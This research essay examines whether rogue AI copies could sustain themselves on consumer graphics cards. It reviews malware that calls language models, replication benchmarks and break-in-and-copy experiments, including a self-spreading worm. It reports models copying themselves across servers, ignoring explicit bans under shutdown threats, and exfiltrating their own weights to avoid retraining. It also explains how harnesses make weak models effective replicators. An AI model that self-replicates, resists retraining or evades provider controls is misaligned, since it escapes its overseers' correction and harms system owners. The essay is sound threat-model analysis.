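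Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the review. It found the intrusions in the records after they had happened, so it did not interrupt any of them. The two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed them either. In one case, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. In another, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which contained ordinary code and not a copy of the model. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour.

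Leaving the datacenter thus makes the most difference to a copy after someone discovers it. An undiscovered agent in a poorly monitored datacenter may be as safe as one in a spare bedroom, and it runs on a much better model. Once it is discovered, the datacenter's operator can stop it and every similar agent on the same machines, while discovering a household copy mainly threatens that copy.

### Malware that uses a model

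Malware offers a second comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several recent malware programs that call a language model while they run. People operate these programs and use the model for particular jobs, so none of them is a rogue AI, but their developers still had to decide where the model would run.

PROMPTFLUX sent requests to Google's Gemini model to have its own code rewritten. It used a hard-coded access key, so it depended on Google continuing to accept that key. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTFLUX and used what it learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. This was an easy case for the provider because Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's machine.

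APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine to collect documents and information about the computers it infected. The malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which it reached through Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could revoke those tokens, but a stolen token lets attackers avoid paying for access and having their identity checked.

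Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is an open-weight model that would fit on a 24 GB gaming card at 4 bits. APT28 could have run it independently but used the version hosted on Hugging Face, probably because a small program that calls a remote model can run on any office computer, while one that brings its own model needs many gigabytes of weights and a good graphics card on every machine. If so, the group preferred wider reach to independence from a provider.

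A third program, QUIETVAULT, used whatever AI tools the victim had already installed to search for passwords and other secrets. This avoids the large download and the need for an account, but works only on machines that have such tools. Google also lists PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write scripts as it runs, but classes it as a proof of concept.

The clearest example of malware that carries its own AI model is a laboratory prototype, a worm from the University of Toronto that ran an open-weight model on a single GPU. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out that a provider's refusals, filters and rate limits have no effect on such a program. They are right, since no provider is involved. But the malware that Google found in live operations in 2025 relied on hosted models or on the victim's own tools, so the attackers had apparently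 not yet found it worth the trouble to run their own model.

### What independence doesn't supply

Running without a provider removes one kind of control over a copy. It doesn't give the copy machines, money or competence, and in some ways it makes all three harder to get.

A hosted agent uses its provider's GPUs, so its harness can run on an old laptop or on one of the free servers that some hosting companies offer. A copy that runs a 33-billion-parameter model on a graphics card needs one of the few million gaming machines with at least 24 GB of VRAM. The hosted agent can therefore run on many more machines, but it depends on the provider.

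A copy on somebody else's computer doesn't have to pay rent, but it still needs money for anything it can't do on that computer. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 includes a small example of how hard that money can be to get. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It eventually found a free email provider that accepted it. The episode is weak evidence about how well the model could earn a living, because it was trying to finish a test, not to support itself. But a copy on a household machine would face the same registration pages and would be a much weaker model.

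Removing a model's refusals also doesn't make it better at the tasks it used to refuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable scale, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Many of the agents ran for days. Their success is poor evidence that a model small enough to run on a gaming card could do the same.

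## Are models that small capable enough to keep themselves going?

A copy running on a gaming card would be limited to a model of about 30 billion parameters. Whether that is enough depends on what the copy has to do, and some of its tasks need hardly any intelligence.

### What a copy must do to last

To last, a copy has to:

- obtain access to a machine, or money to pay for one;
- install itself there, which means getting the weights and harness onto the machine and starting them;
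- keep running through faults such as crashes, full disks and lost connections;
- respond when defenders change something, for example by revoking a password or fixing the flaw that let it in.

Ordinary faults are the easiest of these to handle. Operating systems can restart a crashed program automatically, and malware has survived reboots for decades without AI. Installation takes many steps, but they are much the same each time, so a person or a stronger model can write a script that every copy can reuse. The model has to improvise only when a machine differs from the machines the script was written for.

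Getting access or money takes a long series of steps that depend on other people and their systems. An agent that supports itself through freelance work has to find a job, win it, do it well enough to get paid, and turn the payment into something it can use. A mistake at any step can waste the work done on the others. Responding to defenders is the hardest task to script, because the defenders choose what changes. The agent has to notice that something has stopped working, find out why, and try another approach, perhaps with little time.

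A population that only has to persist somewhere can keep running for a while with restarts and a good script. A growing population also needs new machines, and it will eventually have to deal with defenders.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A copy that fails to set up another copy can usually try again, but one that breaks its own installation, or slows the machine so much that the owner investigates, may be permanently lost. If each copy has a 5% chance per day of a fatal mistake, that alone adds 0.05 to the removal rate *d*, and half of the copies will disappear within two weeks even if nobody is looking for them. At 0.5% per day, losing half takes about four and a half months.

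### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A model with 95% reliability per step scores almost as well as one with 99% on single-step tests, but it completes a 100-step task only about one sixtieth as often. Short tests can therefore hide most of the difference between a small model and a large one.

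If the 95% agent catches half of its mistakes and retries those steps once, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 59%. If it catches every mistake, the chance is 95%.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how models' success rates fall as tasks take more steps. In the most agent-like of the four tasks, a model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Each link revealed only the next one, so the model couldn't plan ahead. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded every time with 2 steps but only 33% of the time with 16. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100% to 13%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps, compared with 13% for the smaller model. With 16 steps, its success rate also fell to 13%.

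These figures are rough, since the rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth and each probably comes from about 15 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also did worse at 4 steps (7%) than at 16, which would not happen if errors steadily compounded. Still, the larger model's advantage at 8 steps is too big to be noise. The models are old and the tasks are artificial, and small models trained more recently for agent work may do considerably better.

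Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from errors, and that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. With a shorter context, success fell faster as steps were added. A copy on a gaming card, which has limited memory, may therefore be less reliable because of its short context as well as its smaller model.

Real tasks may not follow the same arithmetic. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% tasks were a sixth to a quarter as long.

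Ord has since dropped the constant rate and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. That would favor a long-running copy, since one that had started well would probably continue well. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that the risk declines. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If an agent almost always fails the hard ones, its successes on long tasks will come mostly from easy ones, and the average will look as if its risk of failure had declined, even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

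Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs at the same task had the same result every time, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and retrying helps less than the calculation above suggests. Across a population, an obstacle that stops one copy will probably tend to stop every copy that uses the same model. But an agent may also be quite dependable at the tasks it can do. The 95% example is best treated as an illustration of how much reliability matters, since real failures are not spread evenly over steps.

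### How far small models lag

Epoch AI used four measures to estimate that models on a top gaming card trail the frontier by six to twelve months. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), 12.4 on LM Arena (where users vote for the better of two answers), and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that includes the two exams. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. GPT-5 scored 85% the following month.

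The researchers counted only models with up to 40 billion parameters, the most they thought an RTX 5090 could hold at 4 bits. The limit for the previous top card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, was 28 billion. Both limits assume a context of only 8,000 tokens, so a copy that needed a longer record of its work would have to use a smaller model, and the lag would be longer.

None of the four measures shows whether a model can work unattended for days. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, and tuning a model to exam questions does little to help it recover from a failed installation.

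The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another reason to expect a longer lag on agent work. It puts the gap between open and closed models at four months on the Artificial Analysis index but eight months on METR's long tasks. The report suggests that open models may struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers optimize more heavily for mainstream benchmarks. These figures cover open models of any size, so they don't measure how far a 30-billion-parameter model lags.

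Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on Hugging Face, continues to May 2026 and finds that the best score among models it counts as runnable on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months. But the top-scoring model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 142 GB, more than four times the memory of an RTX 5090, so its score is weak evidence of what a gaming card can run.

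### Small models on agent tasks in 2026

More direct evidence comes from tests of small models using tools. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. The best small model matched GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 did better on tasks that required long-term planning and keeping track of constraints over many steps, though it wasn't very reliable at those either. Earning money and responding to defenders are tasks of this kind, so a small model would do worse at them than the overall tie suggests.

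A model's success also depends on how it interacts with the computer. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B 729 office tasks. The model completed 54.5% when it could type commands and write programs, but only 34.8% when it had to use web pages. It did worse than the frontier models tested. A rogue copy could install software mostly by typing commands, but it would usually need websites to open accounts and find paid work. This model would therefore be better at setting up a new copy than at paying for one.

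Dealing with customers is harder still. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B passed about 28% of 500 support scenarios, compared with 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The older Qwen3-14B passed only 14%. The researchers attribute most of the gap between the two Qwen models to their generation, because it was much larger than the difference in size would explain. Small models are thus improving quickly at this work, but a model that fails about 72% of its assignments won't keep many clients.

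Training a small model for a specific kind of work can improve it a great deal. *AgenticQwen* (2026) roughly doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on tool use, from 23.8 to 47.4, close to the score of a 235-billion-parameter model. Someone who wanted to release a self-sustaining agent could train a small model in a similar way. They would need realistic practice tasks, though, which are much easier to build for calling software tools than for evading a defender who keeps changing tactics.

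Developers are now designing small models for agent work. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) presents a Meta model intended to run agents entirely on consumer hardware. Its developers trained it partly on the output of a frontier model, and they claim it can recover from failures and carry out long tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models with only 7 and 3.7 billion parameters beat others of similar size by wide margins at fixing software bugs. These are developers' own results, and beating similar-sized models doesn't show how far a small model is behind the frontier. But the improvements are in roughly the skills a copy would need, so the weaknesses of the 2024 models in Mittal's study should not be treated as permanent.

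A good harness can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses, as it did for the University of Toronto's worm. AISI found that the best harnesses in late 2024 raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a simple harness. A copy can take its harness with it, so a person only has to build it once.

### Tests of replication

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) divided autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a protected system, replicating onto new computers, and persisting on them for long periods. It tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest version of each.

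The score was generous because it was a "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing. Such a score shows that a model can sometimes do a task, which may be enough when a copy can retry with little consequence but isn't enough when one failure gets it removed.

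The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and get past simple security to copy out model weights. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but that replication could soon become possible if models improved in these areas or a person helped them. An open-weight model on a household computer would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would still have to keep running.

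The rise from 5% to 60% that Air and colleagues cite comes from AISI's later results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. Two frontier models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, in which they obtain money and computing power. They struggled to replicate onto new machines and stay there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

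Real replication also requires an agent to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. That rate might be enough for a copy that can safely retry, but it is poor for one that gets a single chance.

### Does the bar stay fixed?

One argument that small models will eventually be able to keep themselves going is that the tasks required, such as installing software or restarting after a crash, don't get harder as better models are trained. If a frontier model can do these tasks, and small models keep following the frontier, then a small model will be able to do them some time later. A lag of six to twelve months would have brought models that run on gaming cards to the frontier level of summer 2025 by summer 2026.

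That date assumes that the lag on exams also holds for replication, which nobody has shown. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year, which supports the general argument. But that score was an average of 35% on six tests, at a time when the best open model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so the finding shows how quickly small models gained a middling ability. A demanding ability, such as running a business unattended, could take much longer or require knowledge that a small model has no room to store.

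The opposing argument is that small models will need to be more capable as defenses improve. Large models will always be able to do more than small ones made with the same methods, and defenders can use the large ones to look for intruders and to fix flaws in their own software before a weaker model finds them. A small model that could have broken into the average computer of 2025 may not be able to break into the average computer of 2027.

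Both arguments are right about some of the tasks. The skill needed for installation and ordinary faults is nearly fixed, and small models probably have it, or come close, when they have a good script. The skill needed to break in, pass identity checks and avoid removal changes, because people are trying to make those tasks harder.

Earning money also gets harder for a small model over time, even if nobody defends against it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Customers can therefore buy the same work from a legitimate provider for less each year. A copy that pays no rent could still profit at very low prices, but it would find it harder to save enough to expand.

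AISLE, a vendor of AI security systems, claims that small models are already good enough for security work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Fort responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by testing cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight models recognized the best-known flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. One of the eight was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which is small enough to run on a 16 GB card.

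The models that fit on a gaming card did much worse on a subtler flaw. Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure, and Google's Gemma 4 31B found only part of the problem. Only a model with about 120 billion parameters gave a complete answer. GPT-OSS-20b was also tested three times on the FreeBSD code after its flaw had been fixed, and it reported a vulnerability every time.

Fort acknowledges that he gave the models the relevant piece of code, often with hints, and did not test them as agents with tools. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay examining the skeptics' case, makes the same point, objecting that the models matched Mythos only after someone had told them where to look and what to look for. In reply, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from AISLE's full system, which has found real flaws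 in widely used software. AISLE builds that system, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model.

His tests suggest that small models know a lot about security. But a rogue copy would also have to search large amounts of unfamiliar code without hints and discard its own false alarms, and the tests give little reason to think it could. Defenders can also run the same cheap models on their own code, where they know what to look at and can ask the programmers.

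Progress at the frontier protects a machine only if its defenses are kept up to date. A small model 12 months behind the frontier will be at a disadvantage against a computer whose defenses are three months behind, but it may have the advantage against one that nobody has updated for two years. A copy only has to compromise enough neglected machines to keep going, so faster progress at the frontier won't by itself stop it.

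## Have small models copied themselves to other machines in experiments?

Under favorable conditions, open-weight models with as few as 14 billion parameters have copied their weights and harness onto a second machine and started a working copy there. A 27-billion-parameter model has also broken into the second machine before copying itself there, and its copies did the same to a third and a fourth. But the researchers chose these machines, made them easy to break into, and gave them graphics cards with far more memory than a gaming card has.

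### Copying with access supplied

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) put 32 open-weight models into the same simple harness and asked each to replicate itself. The target was a container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer) on the same physical server. The prompt included the credentials for requesting the container, so the models didn't have to break in or pay for anything.

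The agent had to move its weights and harness to the other machine, install the software they needed, and start both. It got no instructions for these steps, and the researchers deliberately left some packages off the list of required software. An attempt succeeded if the new copy was running and answered a greeting within the time limit, which was 40 minutes for models of up to 30 billion parameters and two hours for larger ones.

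Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Qwen2.5-32B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B succeeded three times. The paper's introduction gives a 10% success rate for a 14-billion-parameter model, which may refer to Microsoft's Phi-4, the other model of about that size. Both figures are rough, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

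Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the models recovered from errors. Llama-3.3-70B overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met, such as missing programs and wrong file paths. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that failed all ten attempts, overcame obstacles about half as often as Mistral Large.

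Pan and colleagues point out that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a mid-range PC, but they infer this from its size. Their target container had an Nvidia A800, a datacenter card with 80 GB of memory. Their results do give some indirect evidence that quantized copies work. Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 145 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the copies that ran on that single card must have been quantized.

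Air and colleagues later objected that the agent in this experiment had access to the target from the start and that no replica went on to make another. Guan and colleagues similarly object that such tests don't show whether an agent can spread through a varied network by breaking into it. The objection about access matters most for a population that has to steal its machines. An agent that rented a server, or received one from a sympathetic person, would start with access to it, much as the agents in this experiment did.

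The remaining objection is that the researchers told the agents to replicate. This doesn't affect the danger from someone releasing a replicating agent on purpose, but it matters a great deal if the concern is agents that start replicating on their own. Pan and colleagues tried to address the objection with an extra test of Qwen2.5-72B. They left a notice on its machine that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old system, then asked the agent to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing processes. The agent copied itself to another machine. But telling an agent to keep a system running through a shutdown is very close to telling it to copy the system, so this is weak evidence of spontaneous replication.

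In another test, the same model had to copy itself onto targets with missing software, blocked network ports or too little disk space. It overcame all three problems, in some cases by ending other programs or deleting files already on the target. On a household computer, the owner would likely notice such changes.

### Do models replicate without being told to?

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically. They gave 21 models ordinary maintenance work on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with management software that can start or stop extra instances of a service on request. Each agent was itself one of these services, and the instructions didn't mention replication. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations.

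In one situation, the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level as demand rose, which took two extra instances. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 instances over ten trials, exactly as many as it needed. Qwen2.5-72B started 66, more than it needed in every trial. Both models had a 100% success rate at replication, so Zhang and colleagues argue that success rates are a poor guide to risk and that researchers should count unnecessary copies instead.

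Some models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card also started too many copies. Qwen3-32B did so in 80% of trials when it reasoned before acting and in 100% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 50% and 70%.

In the other situation, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shut instances down. The ranking partly reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 starting more instances than necessary in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. These tests therefore don't measure a stable disposition that a model carries from one task to the next.

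Zhang and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The agents had permission to start instances, and their job was to keep a service running. A cautious human engineer might also start six instances when two would be enough. The cluster's software did the copying. Hosted models such as Claude stayed on their providers' servers, so their new instances were not independent copies.

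A variation on the workload test is more informative because its instructions forbade using the cluster's resources. Under this ban, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, still replicated in 90%. According to the paper's text, the Claude models complied fully, but in its results table Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial despite the ban.

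The researchers then kept the ban and added a warning that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown. The rate for o4-mini rose from 20% to 30%. They interpreted this as a tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake, but the increase was only one more trial out of ten. Qwen3-32B ignored the ban just as often without the warning as with it, which looks more like poor instruction-following than a drive to survive. A small model that ignores explicit limits could still cause trouble, but a rogue population probably needs agents that pursue replication more consistently.

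Larger models have shown stronger signs of this behavior in other studies. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Such behavior seems to depend heavily on the experimental setup, and we can infer little from it about models small enough to fit on a gaming card.

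### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues measured whether a model could replicate, not whether it would want to, and this time the agent started without access to the target. Each run used two containers on a GPU server. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single deliberate flaw. The researchers named the target in the prompt and told the agent to take control of it, but did not describe the flaw. An agent that found and used the flaw could obtain login details for the whole machine, then use them to install a copy of itself.

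The open-weight models ran in general-purpose coding harnesses that the researchers had not tuned for the task. One agent broke into the target machine, then launched a second agent with an empty context to copy the model. The researchers split the work because a single agent tended to run out of context before it finished.

They tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

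| Model | Cards | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

In the refused runs, the model declined to attack the target, often on the grounds that access was unauthorized. Air and colleagues exclude these runs from their main rates. That makes sense for judging what could be done by a determined person, who can rephrase the request or retrain the model. But refusals should be counted when judging an agent that decides for itself whether to attack, because they are part of its behavior.

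Qwen3.6-27B's result is the best of the four and the most relevant to consumer hardware. It doesn't show that smaller models are better at the task. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 22% to 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 10% to 33% for the 122-billion-parameter model. The larger model also ran in a different harness and had to move about 119 GB of weights.

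The two models with 35 billion parameters are easier to compare because one is the direct successor of the other. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the target in 36% of its runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 81%. The older model took control nine times but never located its own weights, so it made no copies. The newer one produced four working copies. The increase in break-ins is probably not due to chance, though the difference in copies could be.

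The counts at each milestone show where runs failed. The last three columns give results for the 122-billion-parameter model over successive hops, where a hop is one round of breaking in and copying.

| Milestone | 27B, first hop | 122B, first hop | 122B, second hop | 122B, third hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 48 | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Found the web application | 48 | 45 | 114 | 94 |
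| Obtained login details | 28 | 34 | 108 | 93 |
| Logged in | 28 | 31 | 90 | 91 |
| Gained full control | 28 | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Located the model's files | 27 | 12 | 49 | 24 |
| Copied the weights | 27 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Started the model | 16 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Copy answered requests | 16 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

(At the second hop, the flaw allowed some agents to gain control without logging in, so the count goes up at that point.)

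When Qwen3.6-27B failed, it usually failed to break in or, later, to start the model on the new machine. Half of the larger model's remaining runs failed when one agent had to launch the other. Air and colleagues say that failures in the copying phase typically came from overflowing context or timed-out transfers, not from limits on the model's ability. Gaming cards have little room for context, so overflows could be more common on consumer hardware.

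Hosted models can't copy their own weights, so in the same test they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs without a refusal, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5, released seven months before GPT-5.4, in 0%.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of their runs, so Air and colleagues describe the small model as matching GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was better at breaking in, gaining control of the target in 94% of its runs, compared with 58% for Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison of overall success rates also favors the small model because GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large and its runs used one agent for the whole job.

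### Do the copies make copies?

For a population to last, copies must be able to produce further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful run, then having the copy on that machine attack a new target with a different flaw. The 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

All of the decline came after the model had gained full control of the target machine. Of the runs that got that far, 30% led to a working copy on the first hop, 9% on the second and 7% on the third. The model gained full control more often on the later hops, in about 95% of runs compared with 64% on the first. The model itself had not deteriorated, because its weights are a file that is copied exactly.

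The decline may occur because an agent on a later hop has to reproduce an installation that another agent improvised, with files in unexpected places. The targets also differed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of hops from the effect of the target. If untidy installations do cause the decline, a standard installer would fix most of it.

These rates apply to each hop separately, because the researchers started each later hop from a successful earlier one. At these rates, an unaided chain with one attempt per hop would succeed about once in 900 tries. A real agent might get many attempts, which would improve its odds considerably.

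Air and colleagues also ran a chain without saved states. They rented four servers from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the next server, copied itself there and started the copy, which attacked the following server in the same way. The agents completed three hops without human help in 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

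This is the clearest demonstration so far that a model of this size can keep copying itself for several generations on its own. Only one run was reported, so the success rate is unknown. If each hop succeeded 33% of the time, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time on a single attempt. The researchers had also set up each server so that the same name pointed to the next target, which meant the agents didn't have to search for one.

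### The Toronto worm

In the most elaborate test of the idea in June 2026, Guan and colleagues released a worm that had to find its own targets on a simulated company network of 33 machines. The network was isolated from the internet and included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as cameras. Each machine had at least one planted flaw. The flaws were well-known software bugs or configuration mistakes, such as default passwords.

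The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it correctly identified the flaws on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

The paper's summary of these results appears to misstate the share of the network that the worm took over. It gives 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of correctly identified flaws that the worm used. The other percentage in the same sentence, 61.8% for machines the worm installed itself on, is correct.

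A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable approach but wrote a faulty command. It reached more of the network than a 44% success rate would suggest because different instances kept retrying the difficult machines. These retries took time, and the worm needed about five days to reach half of the network.

The worm also took over machines with flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three such machines, using published information that the harness supplied. A worm running an old model may therefore still be able to exploit newer flaws.

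#### What the harness did

The model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, and by itself it was poor at this kind of work. Guan and colleagues report that it lost track of long tasks, repeated approaches that had already failed, forgot information it had found earlier, lacked specialist knowledge and wrote unreliable code.

The researchers designed the harness to compensate for these weaknesses. It divided an attack into eight phases and gave the model only the tools and information relevant to the current phase. Within each phase, it called the model separately to draft a plan, compare it with past failures, choose an action, summarize the result and judge whether the agent was making progress. If the agent wasn't, the harness made it try something else or move to another machine. The harness also stored findings in a memory outside the model's context and retrieved them when they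 were relevant.

The model had often failed to install the worm's software on unfamiliar systems, so the researchers also added tools to the harness to handle the usual steps, leaving the model to deal with exceptions. With these tools, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

This is good evidence that a weak model can do much more with a carefully designed harness. It also means that people supplied much of the worm's competence in advance. Someone releasing a worm on purpose could do the same, given enough skill. An agent that started replicating on its own initiative would have to use whatever harness it had or write a better one.

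#### Machines that share a model

Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that an instance on a machine without a GPU sends its requests to an instance on a machine with one, and switches to another if the first becomes unavailable. This lets the worm operate from devices that can't run the model, such as a camera or an office desktop.

An installation of this kind has a harness but no model, so it stops working if every GPU host it can reach goes offline. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore measures how far the worm's software spread and is a poor guide to how many self-sufficient copies existed.

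In the main runs, none of the machines in the simulated company ran the model. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put them all in a shared pool outside the network. Requests to the model traveled back through the chain of infected machines to the starting machine, which passed them to the pool. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the worm would survive the loss of its GPU hosts, although Guan and colleagues present having no single point of failure as a central feature of the design.

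Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs. Starting with full control of the machine, the worm installed the model, got it running and launched an instance that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It installed its software without the model, a simpler job, in 30 of the 32. They attribute most of the difference to ordinary problems with setting up a model, such as incompatible software, and think a better harness would remove much of it.

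If the worm took over GPU hosts as often as other machines, its chance of producing a self-sufficient copy would be about 30% per attempt (44% × 69%), close to Qwen3.6-27B's 33% in the experiment by Air and colleagues. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the targets and harnesses were so different, but both rates for an easy target are well above zero and well below one half.

The shared pool also affects the timing, because each run had the equivalent of two large cards from the start, enough for about ten requests at once. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single card could have spread more slowly.

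### How close is this to a consumer machine?

None of these copies ran on a gaming card. The agents in both break-in experiments ran on cards with at least 80 GB of memory, and the largest gaming card has 32 GB.

The Toronto worm's model was almost certainly too large for an RTX 5090. Guan and colleagues don't name the model, but they report that with it loaded, an 80 GB card had room for about three simultaneous requests and a 96 GB card for about six. If the extra 16 GB accounts for the three extra requests, a rough estimate is that each request needed about 5 GB and the model itself about 64 GB. The model could fit on a consumer computer with 128 GB of shared memory, but it would run more slowly there.

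Qwen3.6-27B is a much better candidate because its 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB card. It is therefore plausible that consumer hardware could reproduce Air and colleagues' result, as they infer. Rounded weights and less room for context would make the agent less reliable. But if they reduced its chance of passing each of the eight milestones by 5%, its overall success rate would only fall from 33% to about 22%.

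Copying would also take longer over a slow home connection, which would need about three hours just to upload the 4-bit weights. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. Some of the agents, without being prompted, avoided the upload by downloading the weights from a public site.

The difference between the targets and household computers is much larger. Air and colleagues used Linux servers running web applications, which few households have. Their applications also exposed login details for the whole machine, which they say real applications rarely do. The Toronto network included Windows machines, but the worm was relatively weak at gaining full control of them. Neither experiment included antivirus software or any other active defense, and every machine had a flaw for the agent to find. Most machines on a real network might have no flaw that a small model could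 use.

The experiments therefore support the claim that a model small enough to run on a gaming card can often install a working copy of itself once it controls a suitable machine. Newer small models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, may do so more reliably. The experiments offer much less support for the idea that such a model could gain control of household machines.

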